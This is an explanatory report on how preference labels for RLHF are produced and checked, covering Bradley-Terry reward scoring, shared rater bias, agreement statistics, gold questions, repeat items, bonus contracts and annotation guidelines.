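# Rater training, gold-question checks and incentive design in preference annotation

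## What preference labels are and the two ways they go wrong

Preference annotation means comparing two or more AI answers to the same prompt and recording which is better. The people who do this, called raters, are usually paid. Developers use the resulting labels to train language models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers rely on labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert also points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

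Organisations try to improve the labels in several ways. Written guidelines set out which qualities raters should reward, and training lets raters practise applying them before their labels count. In a calibration session, raters label the same items, compare results with each other or with an expert, and resolve their differences. Gold questions are items with a known answer that the team mixes, unmarked, into ordinary work. Experts or the team itself usually write the answer key. An instructed check tells the rater which option to pick, so it tests only whether the rater read the text. A repeat item appears twice for the same rater and measures self-consistency. Agreement monitoring tracks how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. Bonuses reward accuracy, usually measured against an answer key. Peer prediction needs no key. It scores each rater's report against other raters'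 reports, under rules meant to make honest reporting earn the most.

A single project often combines several of these practices. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own answers, had three trained in-house raters score each answer. The researchers removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks and gave their work to others. Accuracy on a gold set of 210 items averaged 91%, and all three raters agreed 81% of the time. A separate team with more training on the same guidelines had labelled the gold set, so the 91% measures how closely ordinary raters matched senior ones, and any mistake that both teams habitually made would have raised it. High scores of this kind therefore don't show whether such practices reduce the errors that raters share, or only careless and inconsistent ones.

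### How a comparison becomes a score

A rater typically sees a prompt or a whole conversation, followed by two candidate answers. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Teams commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training, so slight and strong preferences count the same. The label also shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and Lambert notes that every answer offered may be wrong.

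Many developers buy their labels from vendors. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, which outsiders rarely see. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Partly for this reason, much of the evidence on rater quality comes from crowdsourcing, psychology, economics and exam marking, where the tasks differ from preference annotation in important ways.

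The standard way to turn choices into scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe its use in reward modelling. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the two numbers imply a probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

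If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same chance, since only the gap matters.

Training fits the reward model's scores to the raters' labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the loss for each label as the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model scores A 1.0 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over all labels, and if 73 of every 100 labels favour A, a gap of about 1.0 minimises the loss for that pair. Whether A is true or useful affects the scores only through the raters' choices.

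### Random error and shared bias

A random error varies by chance between raters or occasions, such as when one rater clicks the wrong side or another skims the prompt. Averaging many labels removes these errors. A shared bias is a systematic error that most raters make in the same direction, so it remains after averaging.

Majority voting corrects most independent mistakes, but it can amplify an error that most raters are prone to. Suppose nine raters vote on which of two answers is correct, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least five of them make a mistake on the same item, which happens on fewer than one item in a thousand. Now suppose one answer is wrong but polished, and each rater has a 70% chance of choosing it. The majority then picks the wrong answer about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single rater.

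| Number of raters | Majority right, if each is right 90% of the time | Majority wrong, if each has a 70% chance of being fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 78% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 25 | above 99.9% | 98% |

The favourable column is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises: each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters' chances of being right are independent. The polished answer breaks the first premise. The second can easily fail too, because people who never meet can still share causes of error. The encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared surroundings such as noise or heat. Preference raters have all read the same guidelines and the same two answers, often in the same interface.

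Real batches mix easy items with misleading ones, so average accuracy can rise while accuracy on the misleading items falls. Suppose 90% of pairs are ordinary, and each rater judges them correctly 90% of the time. The other 10% contain a polished wrong answer that fools each rater with 70% probability. One rater gets 84% of all pairs right, and a majority vote of nine gets about 91%. On the misleading pairs, however, accuracy falls from 30% to 10%. These pairs account for under half of the single rater's errors but nearly all of the panel's.

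The same contrast shows up in reward scores. Liu and colleagues model a careless label as a coin flip. If a fifth of labels are coin flips, a true preference of 73% appears in the data as about 68%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.0 to roughly 0.78. Carelessness of this sort weakens the signal without reversing it. (Collecting more labels makes the direction of the preference more certain, although it does not restore the lost part of the gap.)

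If labels shift in one direction, the reward model can learn to score one of two equally good answers higher. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider the possibility that stressful working conditions change what raters reward. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of labels come from raters affected in this way, and each of those labels is 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain style of answer. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, the overall preference for that style rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.12 between two equally good answers. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the gap, and later training against the reward model can enlarge its effect.

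The paper also distinguishes a shift from a correlation, which are easy to confuse. A shift survives averaging even when raters err independently, as in the nine-rater case. Correlation between raters reduces how much information each extra label adds. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters, and the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. The paper therefore shows how such a bias would behave but leaves open whether it exists.

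### What agreement statistics measure

Since preference labels rarely come with known answers, teams often fall back on asking whether raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people choosing at random will also coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_e the proportion expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate:

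| | Second doctor: abnormal | Second doctor: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First doctor: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The two doctors agree on 17 of 20 recordings, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.85. The first doctor calls 30% of recordings abnormal and the second 45%. Two people guessing at those rates would agree with probability 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

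The table does not show the babies' actual condition. Kappa measures consistency, not correctness. For example, suppose two raters each independently pick the better answer 95% of the time, and the better answer appears equally often on the left and on the right. They will agree on 90.5% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.81. Both figures would be the same if each rater instead picked the worse answer 95% of the time.

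Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) simulates raters who mislabel 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. Their kappa is only 0.25, which would alarm most teams, but their errors are independent, so the majority vote approaches the truth as raters are added. A classifier that is right 99% of the time scores 74% against a single rater and 88% against the majority of five.

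Errors that a classifier shares with the raters have the opposite effect and inflate its score. In another of their examples, the human labels are 90% accurate, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% scores 90% against them because it repeats all of the raters' mistakes. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for when an AI judge can replace human raters, acknowledges this as a limitation of every test that uses human labels as its reference.

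### When a preference can be wrong

The nine-rater example assumed that one of the two answers was correct, but many comparisons have no correct answer. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a more ordinary example, in which a detailed answer suits one user but seems too long to another.

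Liu and colleagues treat the quantity behind a preference label as the share of a population that would prefer A to B. Each careful label is one draw from that population. If 73% of people prefer A, a rater who picks B has not made a mistake, and a team that penalises that choice is penalising a legitimate minority view.

Some tasks allow either reading. Resnick and colleagues give the example of judging whether a social media post is "dehumanizing". A platform can hold that its policy settles every case, so raters who differ from the policy are wrong. It can also hold that a post 90% of raters call dehumanizing is more dehumanizing than one 60% do. The labels are the same under both readings, so whether a dissenting label counts as an error depends only on what the platform chooses to measure.

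Disagreement by itself is therefore a poor measure of error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which three to five raters judged each pair, and found that raters diverged on which answer was better in 24% of cases, after setting aside those with only ties or slight preferences. Some of that disagreement will come from carelessness and some from the ambiguity and differences in values that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes, but the percentage doesn't show how much comes from each.

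In other comparisons, a rater, or someone with more time, can check whether an answer makes a false claim or breaks an instruction. If a user asks for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g, a program can check the result. Tone, warmth and level of detail are usually matters of taste. The rater guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) make a similar distinction. They treat fabricated references, invented quotations and made-up statistics as critical errors that will typically outweigh an answer's other merits, and they reserve the "tie" label for answers of comparably high quality whose differences are minor or stylistic.

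A single label often reflects both correctness and style. A rater who prefers A may have noticed an error in B, liked A's style, or both, and a binary label does not record which. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of AI judges, sorted 17 datasets by whether their labels came from preferences or from benchmarks, and cautioned that preference labels may also depend on correctness.

People can also miss faults that they could have checked. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people use AI for everyday decisions, six participants identified an answer that broke one of the stated constraints, and only one identified a factual error. The pilot was tiny and its participants were not trained raters, so it can't be used to estimate how often raters miss such faults. But it suggests that checking an answer against the request is easier than checking it against the facts.

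A rater tendency counts as an error here only when it departs from a stated target, which may be factual accuracy, obedience to the user's instruction, a written guideline or the preferences of a defined population. For example, raters who favour long answers make no error if the team wants to measure readers' preferences and readers prefer long answers. The same tendency is an error if the guidelines call for brevity, or if it leads raters to choose an answer despite a false claim that the team asked them to penalise. The answer key is meant to record the target, but it may be wrong. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that even carefully built gold sets may contain mistakes. A rater who reproduces a mistake in the key passes the gold question but mislabels the item.

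## The view that low effort is the main fault, and the checks and bonuses built on it

The simplest explanation for bad labels is that raters do not read carefully enough. To make a proper comparison, a rater has to read both answers, check some of their claims and judge the answers against the guidelines, but a label from a rater who skips all of that looks no different. Suppose a vendor pays $2 per comparison. A rater who spends ten minutes on each earns $12 an hour, and one who spends a minute earns $120. Economists call this moral hazard. Effort burdens the worker and benefits the employer, who cannot see how much effort the worker made.

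Low effort is unusually hard to catch in preference annotation because an unpopular choice may reflect a minority taste. Liu and colleagues point out that training pools one rater's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data, so nobody can trace the finished model's faults to one careless rater. They also cite estimates that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets, although these estimates may include honest disagreement.

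A contractor who has trained models for several firms claimed to either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or pick the worst answer on purpose, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises reporting by the news site 404 Media. If behaviour like this is the main fault, the solution is to measure effort and pay for it.

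### The careful-or-coin-flip model

Liu and colleagues build this view into their coin-flip model of careless labels. They give each rater one number, η, which is the probability that the rater judges an item carefully instead of flipping a coin. The company wants to know η but sees only the labels.

In the model, η is the same for every item, whereas a real rater might read short answers closely and skim long ones. Careless labels also fall evenly on both sides in the model. A hurried rater may instead rely on a cue such as length or confident tone, and if many hurried raters use the same cue, low effort produces a shared bias. The contractor who deliberately chose the worst answer doesn't fit the model either. A check that works well in the model is therefore good at detecting random guessing, which is only one form of low effort.

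### Expert audits

The most familiar check is an audit. An expert labels a random sample of the rater's items again, and the company counts how often the two agree. Let p be the share of careful raters who would choose answer A, and p_e the probability that the expert would choose it. The chance that rater and expert agree is

agreement = (1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), averaged over the items.

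The number c measures how strongly raters and the expert favor the same answer. It is 1 if they would all choose the same answer, and 0 if the raters are evenly split or the expert is equally likely to choose either answer. If 73% of careful raters choose the popular answer and the expert has the same 73% chance of choosing it, c is about 0.21.

When c = 0.2, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert on 60% of items, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of them (η = 0.8) agrees on 58%. An auditor can distinguish the two only by this difference of two percentage points. By a standard sample-size calculation, the auditor would need about 6,500 items to keep the risk of failing the careful rater and the risk of passing the careless one at 5% each.

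An ideal auditor could do better by giving more weight to pairs with a clear winner. Liu and colleagues work out a limit that no auditor can beat:

chance of failing a careful rater + chance of passing a careless one ≥ ½ exp(−nD)

Here n is the number of audited items, and D measures how different the two raters' labels look per item. If careful people split 73 to 27 on every pair, D would be about 0.005 for the two raters above. The auditor would have to check about 310 items before the two error rates could sum to less than 10%, even if the auditor knew the true split on every pair.

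The paper applies the same bound to four preference datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the bound reaches a tolerable level only at roughly 100 to 500 audited items per rater. Skywork, a curated collection in which most pairs have a clear winner, needs far fewer. These best-case figures depend on estimates of how much people disagree. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, the estimates come from reward models. UltraFeedback's come from scores that GPT-4 assigned, so that dataset provides little evidence about human raters.

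In an example from Liu and colleagues, a rater labels 1,000 items a week and the company assesses the rater weekly. Having experts audit a few hundred items per rater each week would cost so much that the company might as well have the experts do the labelling, and it would then have to assess the experts.

### Repeat items

Repeat items replace the expert with the rater's own earlier answer. In the model, the expected share of matching answers is

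self-agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ (delta) stands for honest inconsistency. A careful rater contradicts an earlier choice with probability δ/2. At δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of their choices and a rater with η = 0.8 repeats 86%. That gap of nine points is much easier to detect than the audit's two, and about 120 repeats are enough for the same 5% risks.

| Check | Score if always careful | Score if guessing on a fifth of items | Items needed to tell them apart |
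|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit, c = 0.2 | 60% | 58% | about 6,500 |
| Repeat item, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 120 |
| Gold question with an unmistakable answer | 100% | 90% | about 30 |

In the model, repeats work better than audits whenever 1 − δ is larger than c. Liu and colleagues expect this to hold for most preference work because δ should be small, but its size depends on why raters disagree. If a pair splits people 73 to 27 because 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B, each careful rater gives the same answer twice and δ is close to zero. If instead every rater is torn and picks A 73% of the time, a careful rater would repeat their own choice on only 61% of such pairs. δ would then be about 0.79, and a repeat would be no more informative than an audit at c = 0.21. The paper compares the two methods using datasets and simulations with no live raters, so it assumes values of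 δ without measuring them.

Repeating items to check consistency also has practical weaknesses. A rater who remembers an item can copy their earlier choice. A rater who always picks the left-hand response looks perfectly consistent unless the team swaps the sides. Swapping doesn't expose a rater who always picks the longer response, because that bias leads to the same choice each time.

### Gold questions and how to choose them

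Audits are weak because so many pairs are close calls. Gold questions avoid this problem by using only pairs with a clear answer, which pushes c towards 1. A careful rater then gets every gold question right, while one with η = 0.8 gets 90% right and has only a 4% chance of answering 30 gold questions in a row correctly.

Such pairs are hard to find cheaply. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an existing reward model to pick them. The reward model scores both answers in every unlabelled pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability. The team measures certainty as the distance of that probability from one half. A gap of 1.0 gives a certainty of 0.23, and a gap of 5.0 gives 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5. The team takes the few dozen most certain pairs, and human experts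 can then discard any that look wrong.

The researchers tested the idea by comparing a reward model's predictions with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. On the 10% of pairs where the model was most certain, it matched the label more than 90% of the time in most datasets, and two other reward models gave similar results. This is good evidence that the pairs a model is most certain about are rarely close calls, but weaker evidence that the answer key is correct, since the model and the label also match when they share a mistake.

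Gold questions must also resemble ordinary items, because raters who can spot them can save their effort for them. Using the pairs on which a reward model is most certain makes this somewhat harder, since those pairs are probably among the easiest in the batch. A rater who reads just enough to notice an obviously dangerous answer may pass every gold question and still guess on subtle comparisons. The model of rater behavior excludes this possibility because it uses the same η for every item.

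*Quality Control Features*, part of the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, gives sample settings for such checks. An instructed check appears every ten items, and any answer given in under three seconds fails. The tool warns a rater after two failures and blocks them after five. Gold questions appear every 20 items. By default, raters get no feedback on their answers to gold questions, and the tool reports anyone who scores below 70% after ten of these questions.

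That threshold is lenient for a choice between two answers. Someone who flips a coin every time has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten. A rater who guesses on 60% of items has an expected score of exactly 70%. (The settings are examples for a general tool, and nobody designed them for preference work.)

Potato can also automatically add an item to the gold set when at least three raters label it unanimously. Three raters choosing at random between two options will all agree a quarter of the time, so this method works only if most raters are already careful. Potato doesn't count AI raters because they may share errors that would then enter the gold set, though human raters may share errors too.

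### What the Prolific experiment showed

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person was asked to choose the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, two of which were checks. For 45 people, the checks were realistic gold questions, the two pairs for which the reward model had the highest certainty. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Participants received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both checks right. In the instructions, the researchers explained this rule and told participants that the check would look similar to the other questions.

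The researchers then compared the accuracy of passers and failers on the seven ordinary pairs.

| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed both | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic gold questions separated better raters from worse ones more sharply than instructed checks did, plausibly because a participant can obey an instruction without comparing the two answers. The result is suggestive at best, however. Each participant answered only seven ordinary questions, so one extra mistake lowers a score by 14 points, and chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the two gaps in groups this small.

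Liu, Cai and colleagues go further and suggest that realistic gold has a stronger influence on how carefully people work. The experiment cannot show that, because every participant faced checks and could earn the bonus, leaving no comparison group without gold. People who read carefully would pass the checks and do well on the other questions even if the checks changed nobody's behaviour. A team could still use the result to decide whose labels to keep, but measuring the effect of pay on accuracy requires field experiments that vary the pay.

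The experiment could also detect only some kinds of error. The researchers chose ordinary pairs for which a reward model predicted the recorded preference with more than 90% confidence. Accuracy on such pairs measures whether participants notice a fairly obvious difference in safety. It may not predict how they would handle two plausible answers when one contains a false claim.

### Bonuses, linear pay and the pass mark

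A company needs a rule for turning each rater's score into pay. Liu and colleagues study this as a principal-agent problem, the standard economic model of an employer who cannot observe a worker's effort. The company announces a contract, and the rater then chooses the η that best balances pay against effort. They assume that each equal increase in η takes at least as much effort as the one before, and that raters dislike uncertain pay.

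An all-or-nothing bonus adds a fixed sum to base pay if the rater's score reaches a pass mark. Linear pay rises steadily with the score. Suppose a rater answers 100 gold questions with unmistakable answers. One company pays a $10 bonus for at least 90 correct answers, and another pays 10 cents for each correct answer.

| Share of items judged carefully | Chance of reaching 90 out of 100 | Expected bonus | Expected linear pay |
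|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 90% | 99% | $9.89 | $9.50 |
| 80% | 58% | $5.83 | $9.00 |
| 70% | 10% | $1.00 | $8.50 |

Under the bonus, a rater who drops from 100% to 90% care loses an expected 11 cents, while dropping from 90% to 80% loses about $4 more. If each drop saves the rater effort worth $1, the sensible choice is to drop to 90% and stop there. Raters therefore reduce their effort towards the pass mark, because extra care raises the expected bonus mostly in a narrow band around that mark and adds almost nothing well above it.

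More gold questions narrow the band. A rater who judges 85% of items carefully would reach the 90% mark about 87% of the time with 100 questions, but almost always with 1,000. More precise measurement therefore lets raters work closer to the minimum. A company can set the pass mark just below the level of care it wants, although some raters who work at that level will still miss the bonus by chance.

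The risk of bad luck also costs the company money, because raters who dislike risk demand higher pay. Liu and colleagues measure the company's loss against an ideal in which it could see effort directly. With n checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best all-or-nothing bonus and 1/n under the best linear contract. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to 25% of its former size under the linear contract, but only to about 44% under the bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. These rates describe only how fast the loss falls, so they don't show which contract is cheaper with, say, 20 gold questions.

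Earlier theory was more favorable to bonuses. If raters can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, the loss under a bonus falls exponentially as checks are added. This advantage disappears if they can reduce their effort by any amount. The result also depends on raters' attitudes to risk. If they care only about average pay, the right linear contract achieves the ideal outcome with a single check.

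Linear pay can give raters too little reason to take care, a drawback that the convergence rates don't show. In the example, a rater who eases off by ten points loses 50 cents in pay but saves effort worth $1, so the rater would keep easing off. To make care worthwhile, the company would have to pay more than 20 cents per correct answer, perhaps with a lower base. Liu, Cai and colleagues favour the bonus for a related reason, that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much effort raters choose to make.

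The choice of check also affects the contract. One check gives c² / (1 − c²η²) of information about η, with 1 − δ in place of c for repeat items. At η = 0.9, a repeat item with δ = 0.1 gives about 57 times as much information as an audit with c = 0.2. Under linear pay, the company would therefore need about 57 times as many audits as repeats for the same loss.

All of this applies to raters who know the pass mark and decide whether reaching it is worth the effort. If the gold questions are unannounced and no bonus is offered, raters have no mark to aim for, so they neither lower nor raise their effort to meet one. Gold questions then serve mainly to decide whose labels to discard.

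### Whether raters can find the gold

The best-known objection to gold questions is that raters can identify them. Checco, Bates and Demartini argue in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that a gold set is small because somebody has to establish the answers, so the same questions recur. If a project sends each ordinary pair to only one rater, any pair that two raters both remember must be a gold question. The researchers designed a browser plug-in that sends information about the items to a shared server, which infers which ones are most likely to be gold. They report that shuffling the items or generating gold questions with a program does not defeat the plug-in.

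Liu, Cai and colleagues cite this attack as a reason to enlarge the gold set to a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, and reward-model selection makes these easy to find. With a larger set, each question appears less often and colluding raters have more work to do. This probably delays raters from detecting the gold questions but doesn't prevent it, since the plug-in also works on gold questions generated by a program.

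In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco and colleagues found that workers who used the system spent more time on the suspected gold questions but did not neglect the others, so overall quality rose. This result is less damaging than the objection suggests, though people who set out to save effort might use the system differently from the workers tested.

Another approach is to show workers which questions are gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studied tasks such as marking objects in images, where workers can put in a little effort or a lot. Visible gold questions sustained quality better when they appeared both at the start and at regular intervals than when they appeared at only one of those times. Adding warnings and bonuses improved the results further. Visible gold loses the benefit of secrecy, but it gives workers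 feedback and regularly reminds them of the standard. The approach should carry over to preference pairs with a checkable fault, such as a false claim. It is harder to justify for matters of taste, where a warning may push a rater to abandon a legitimate opinion.

Repeat items also guard against sharing. Each rater's repeats come from that rater's own work, so a list compiled by other people is useless. It is still a problem that raters may remember their first answer, particularly if the two appearances are close together.

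### How vendors' checks have fared

Reporting on the industry suggests that vendors have struggled to keep out even crude forms of low effort. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, about a Scale AI programme meant to use subject experts to train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents called "spam", including gibberish, incorrect information and text written by GPT. The company failed to keep these contributors out, although a brief reading of their work should have exposed them.

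Vendors also have to deal with raters who hand the task to a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI contractors lost their work for doing this. Reviewers who look for chatbot use must not tell contractors why they suspect them, according to International Business Times Australia, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Gold questions are hidden for a similar reason. The signs include unusually fast work and repetitive phrasing, which are only indirect evidence of chatbot use and don't establish whether the rater chose the better answer.

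Some companies monitor raters as they work. Contractors on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, told reporters that software could track their activity and capture screenshots, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*. A source familiar with the company said the purpose was to pay contractors accurately. Such records can show that a rater was at the keyboard long enough to read carefully, but they don't prove that the rater did.

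Other reports raise a different problem for the low-effort view, which is that the company itself may limit raters' effort. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes The Guardian's account of a rater who worked on Google's Gemini models through the contractor GlobalLogic. About six months into the job, her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more, and she began to doubt the quality of her work.

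Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a similar case involving a freelance communications expert on a project for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. These individual accounts don't show how common such limits are.

Time limits change what a failed check means. Liu and colleagues' contract model treats η as the rater's choice and the cost of effort as fixed. A shorter timer raises that cost, so the same bonus produces less care, and a rater who would lose all pay for running over has good reason to guess. The rater's gold score would then fall just as a lazy rater's would. Restoring the 30 minutes might improve the labels more than stricter checks or a larger bonus, because the company's own deadline had ruled out the care it wanted.

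## The view that raters lack a common standard, and the guidelines and calibration sessions built on it

A rater with ample time and fair pay still has to decide what "better" means. In *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a university lecture, Zhao (2026) has students vote on two explanations of opportunity cost for a high school student. One is a textbook paragraph, and the other is about a quarter as long and uses the price of a lunch as its example. The students vote without first agreeing whether accuracy, clarity or fit to the audience should decide. On this view, paid raters err because they also lack a common standard. A bonus or closer surveillance would only make them apply their own standards more carefully, so the team should choose one standard and teach it.

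In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds the same gap in professional instructions. OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters could take this to mean they should apply company policy, the community's standards or their own sense of the words. Coyne suggests such confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

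The best support for the view comes from an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The researchers told raters of news summaries little more than that a good summary is useful and makes sense on its own. On two other tasks, researchers and raters picked the same option only about 40% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which continued the work on summaries, reports that the earlier raters liked summaries that copied from the source, and that the resulting model wrote summaries that raters scored highly but researchers thought fairly poor.

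The raters' choices leaned the same way, whereas guesses would have scattered. An unclear standard can therefore produce a shared bias when raters rely on the same cue. Hurried raters might also favour copying, since copied text is easy to check. On this view, a team that has noticed the bias might remove it by telling raters not to reward copying.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 33 computer science students an hour of training and deliberately generic instructions to judge "quality". Two students judged each of 720 pairs, once by comparing the answers directly and once by scoring each answer separately. Their direct comparisons matched 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Pairs that caused sharp disagreement in one format rarely did so in the other. Few pairs therefore seem to be inherently ambiguous, and Dsouza and Kovatchev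 conclude that the difficulty depends more on task design. But careless slips would produce the same pattern, since they have no reason to recur across formats. The experiment also can't show that a clearer standard would have helped, because no group received detailed instructions.

### Writing the guidelines

Suppose a user who is nervous about giving a school talk on Apollo 11 asks for a short account of the mission. Answer A is warm and suggests an opening line, but it names Michael Collins as the second person on the Moon. (Buzz Aldrin was; Collins stayed in orbit.) Answer B is accurate but curt, with only four sentences. Some raters choose A because it would calm the user, while others choose B because the user would repeat A's mistake in front of a class.

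Stiennon and colleagues started by doing many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few raters and discussed the cases on which they disagreed before drafting instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a summary, roughly in order of weight, with accuracy third and style last, so the ranking would favour an accurate summary over a better-written one. But the researchers also told raters that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and that they would learn how to do this through practice.

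In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tried to write the trade-off down. In the final evaluation, raters were to favour the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. They could choose the other one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. A school talk is not high-stakes, so the label depends on whether the wrong astronaut counts as a slight error and whether warmth makes A much more helpful. For the training labels, however, the team had told raters to put helpfulness first. A rater following the instructions could therefore have given the same pair opposite labels at the two stages.

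*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent example from NVIDIA, describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons and prints the guidelines. Raters are to judge overall helpfulness first, then correctness and clarity, and to use length and complexity mostly to break ties. In one worked case, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city beats one with the wrong winner but the right date and city, because the user asked about the winner.

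These guidelines still don't fully settle the case. They require the preference to match the overall helpfulness scores, so a rater who gives A a 4 because it is reassuring and B a 3 because it is curt should choose A. The raters would then disagree about the helpfulness scores instead of the ranking.

Some rules raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. Wang and colleagues ask raters who consider two answers tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. Two raters who flipped coins on such pairs would agree half the time, whereas two who follow the rule always agree. The reward model also learns to slightly favour shorter answers, a shared tendency the team has chosen. The usual alternative is to let raters say they can't decide. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025) recommends this option for image labelling because people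 without it may choose at random or according to a bias.

Guidelines can also be too exact. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell how researchers sorted television programmes by type of violence and focused on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. For concepts that people understand but can't define precisely, Kraus and Kroll would rather rely on intuition than on longer rules.

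### Screening and practice items

Teams usually test raters before they start work. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often candidates agreed with researchers when ranking outputs and flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff of 75% for each. They also graded replies that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code and fluency for other languages.

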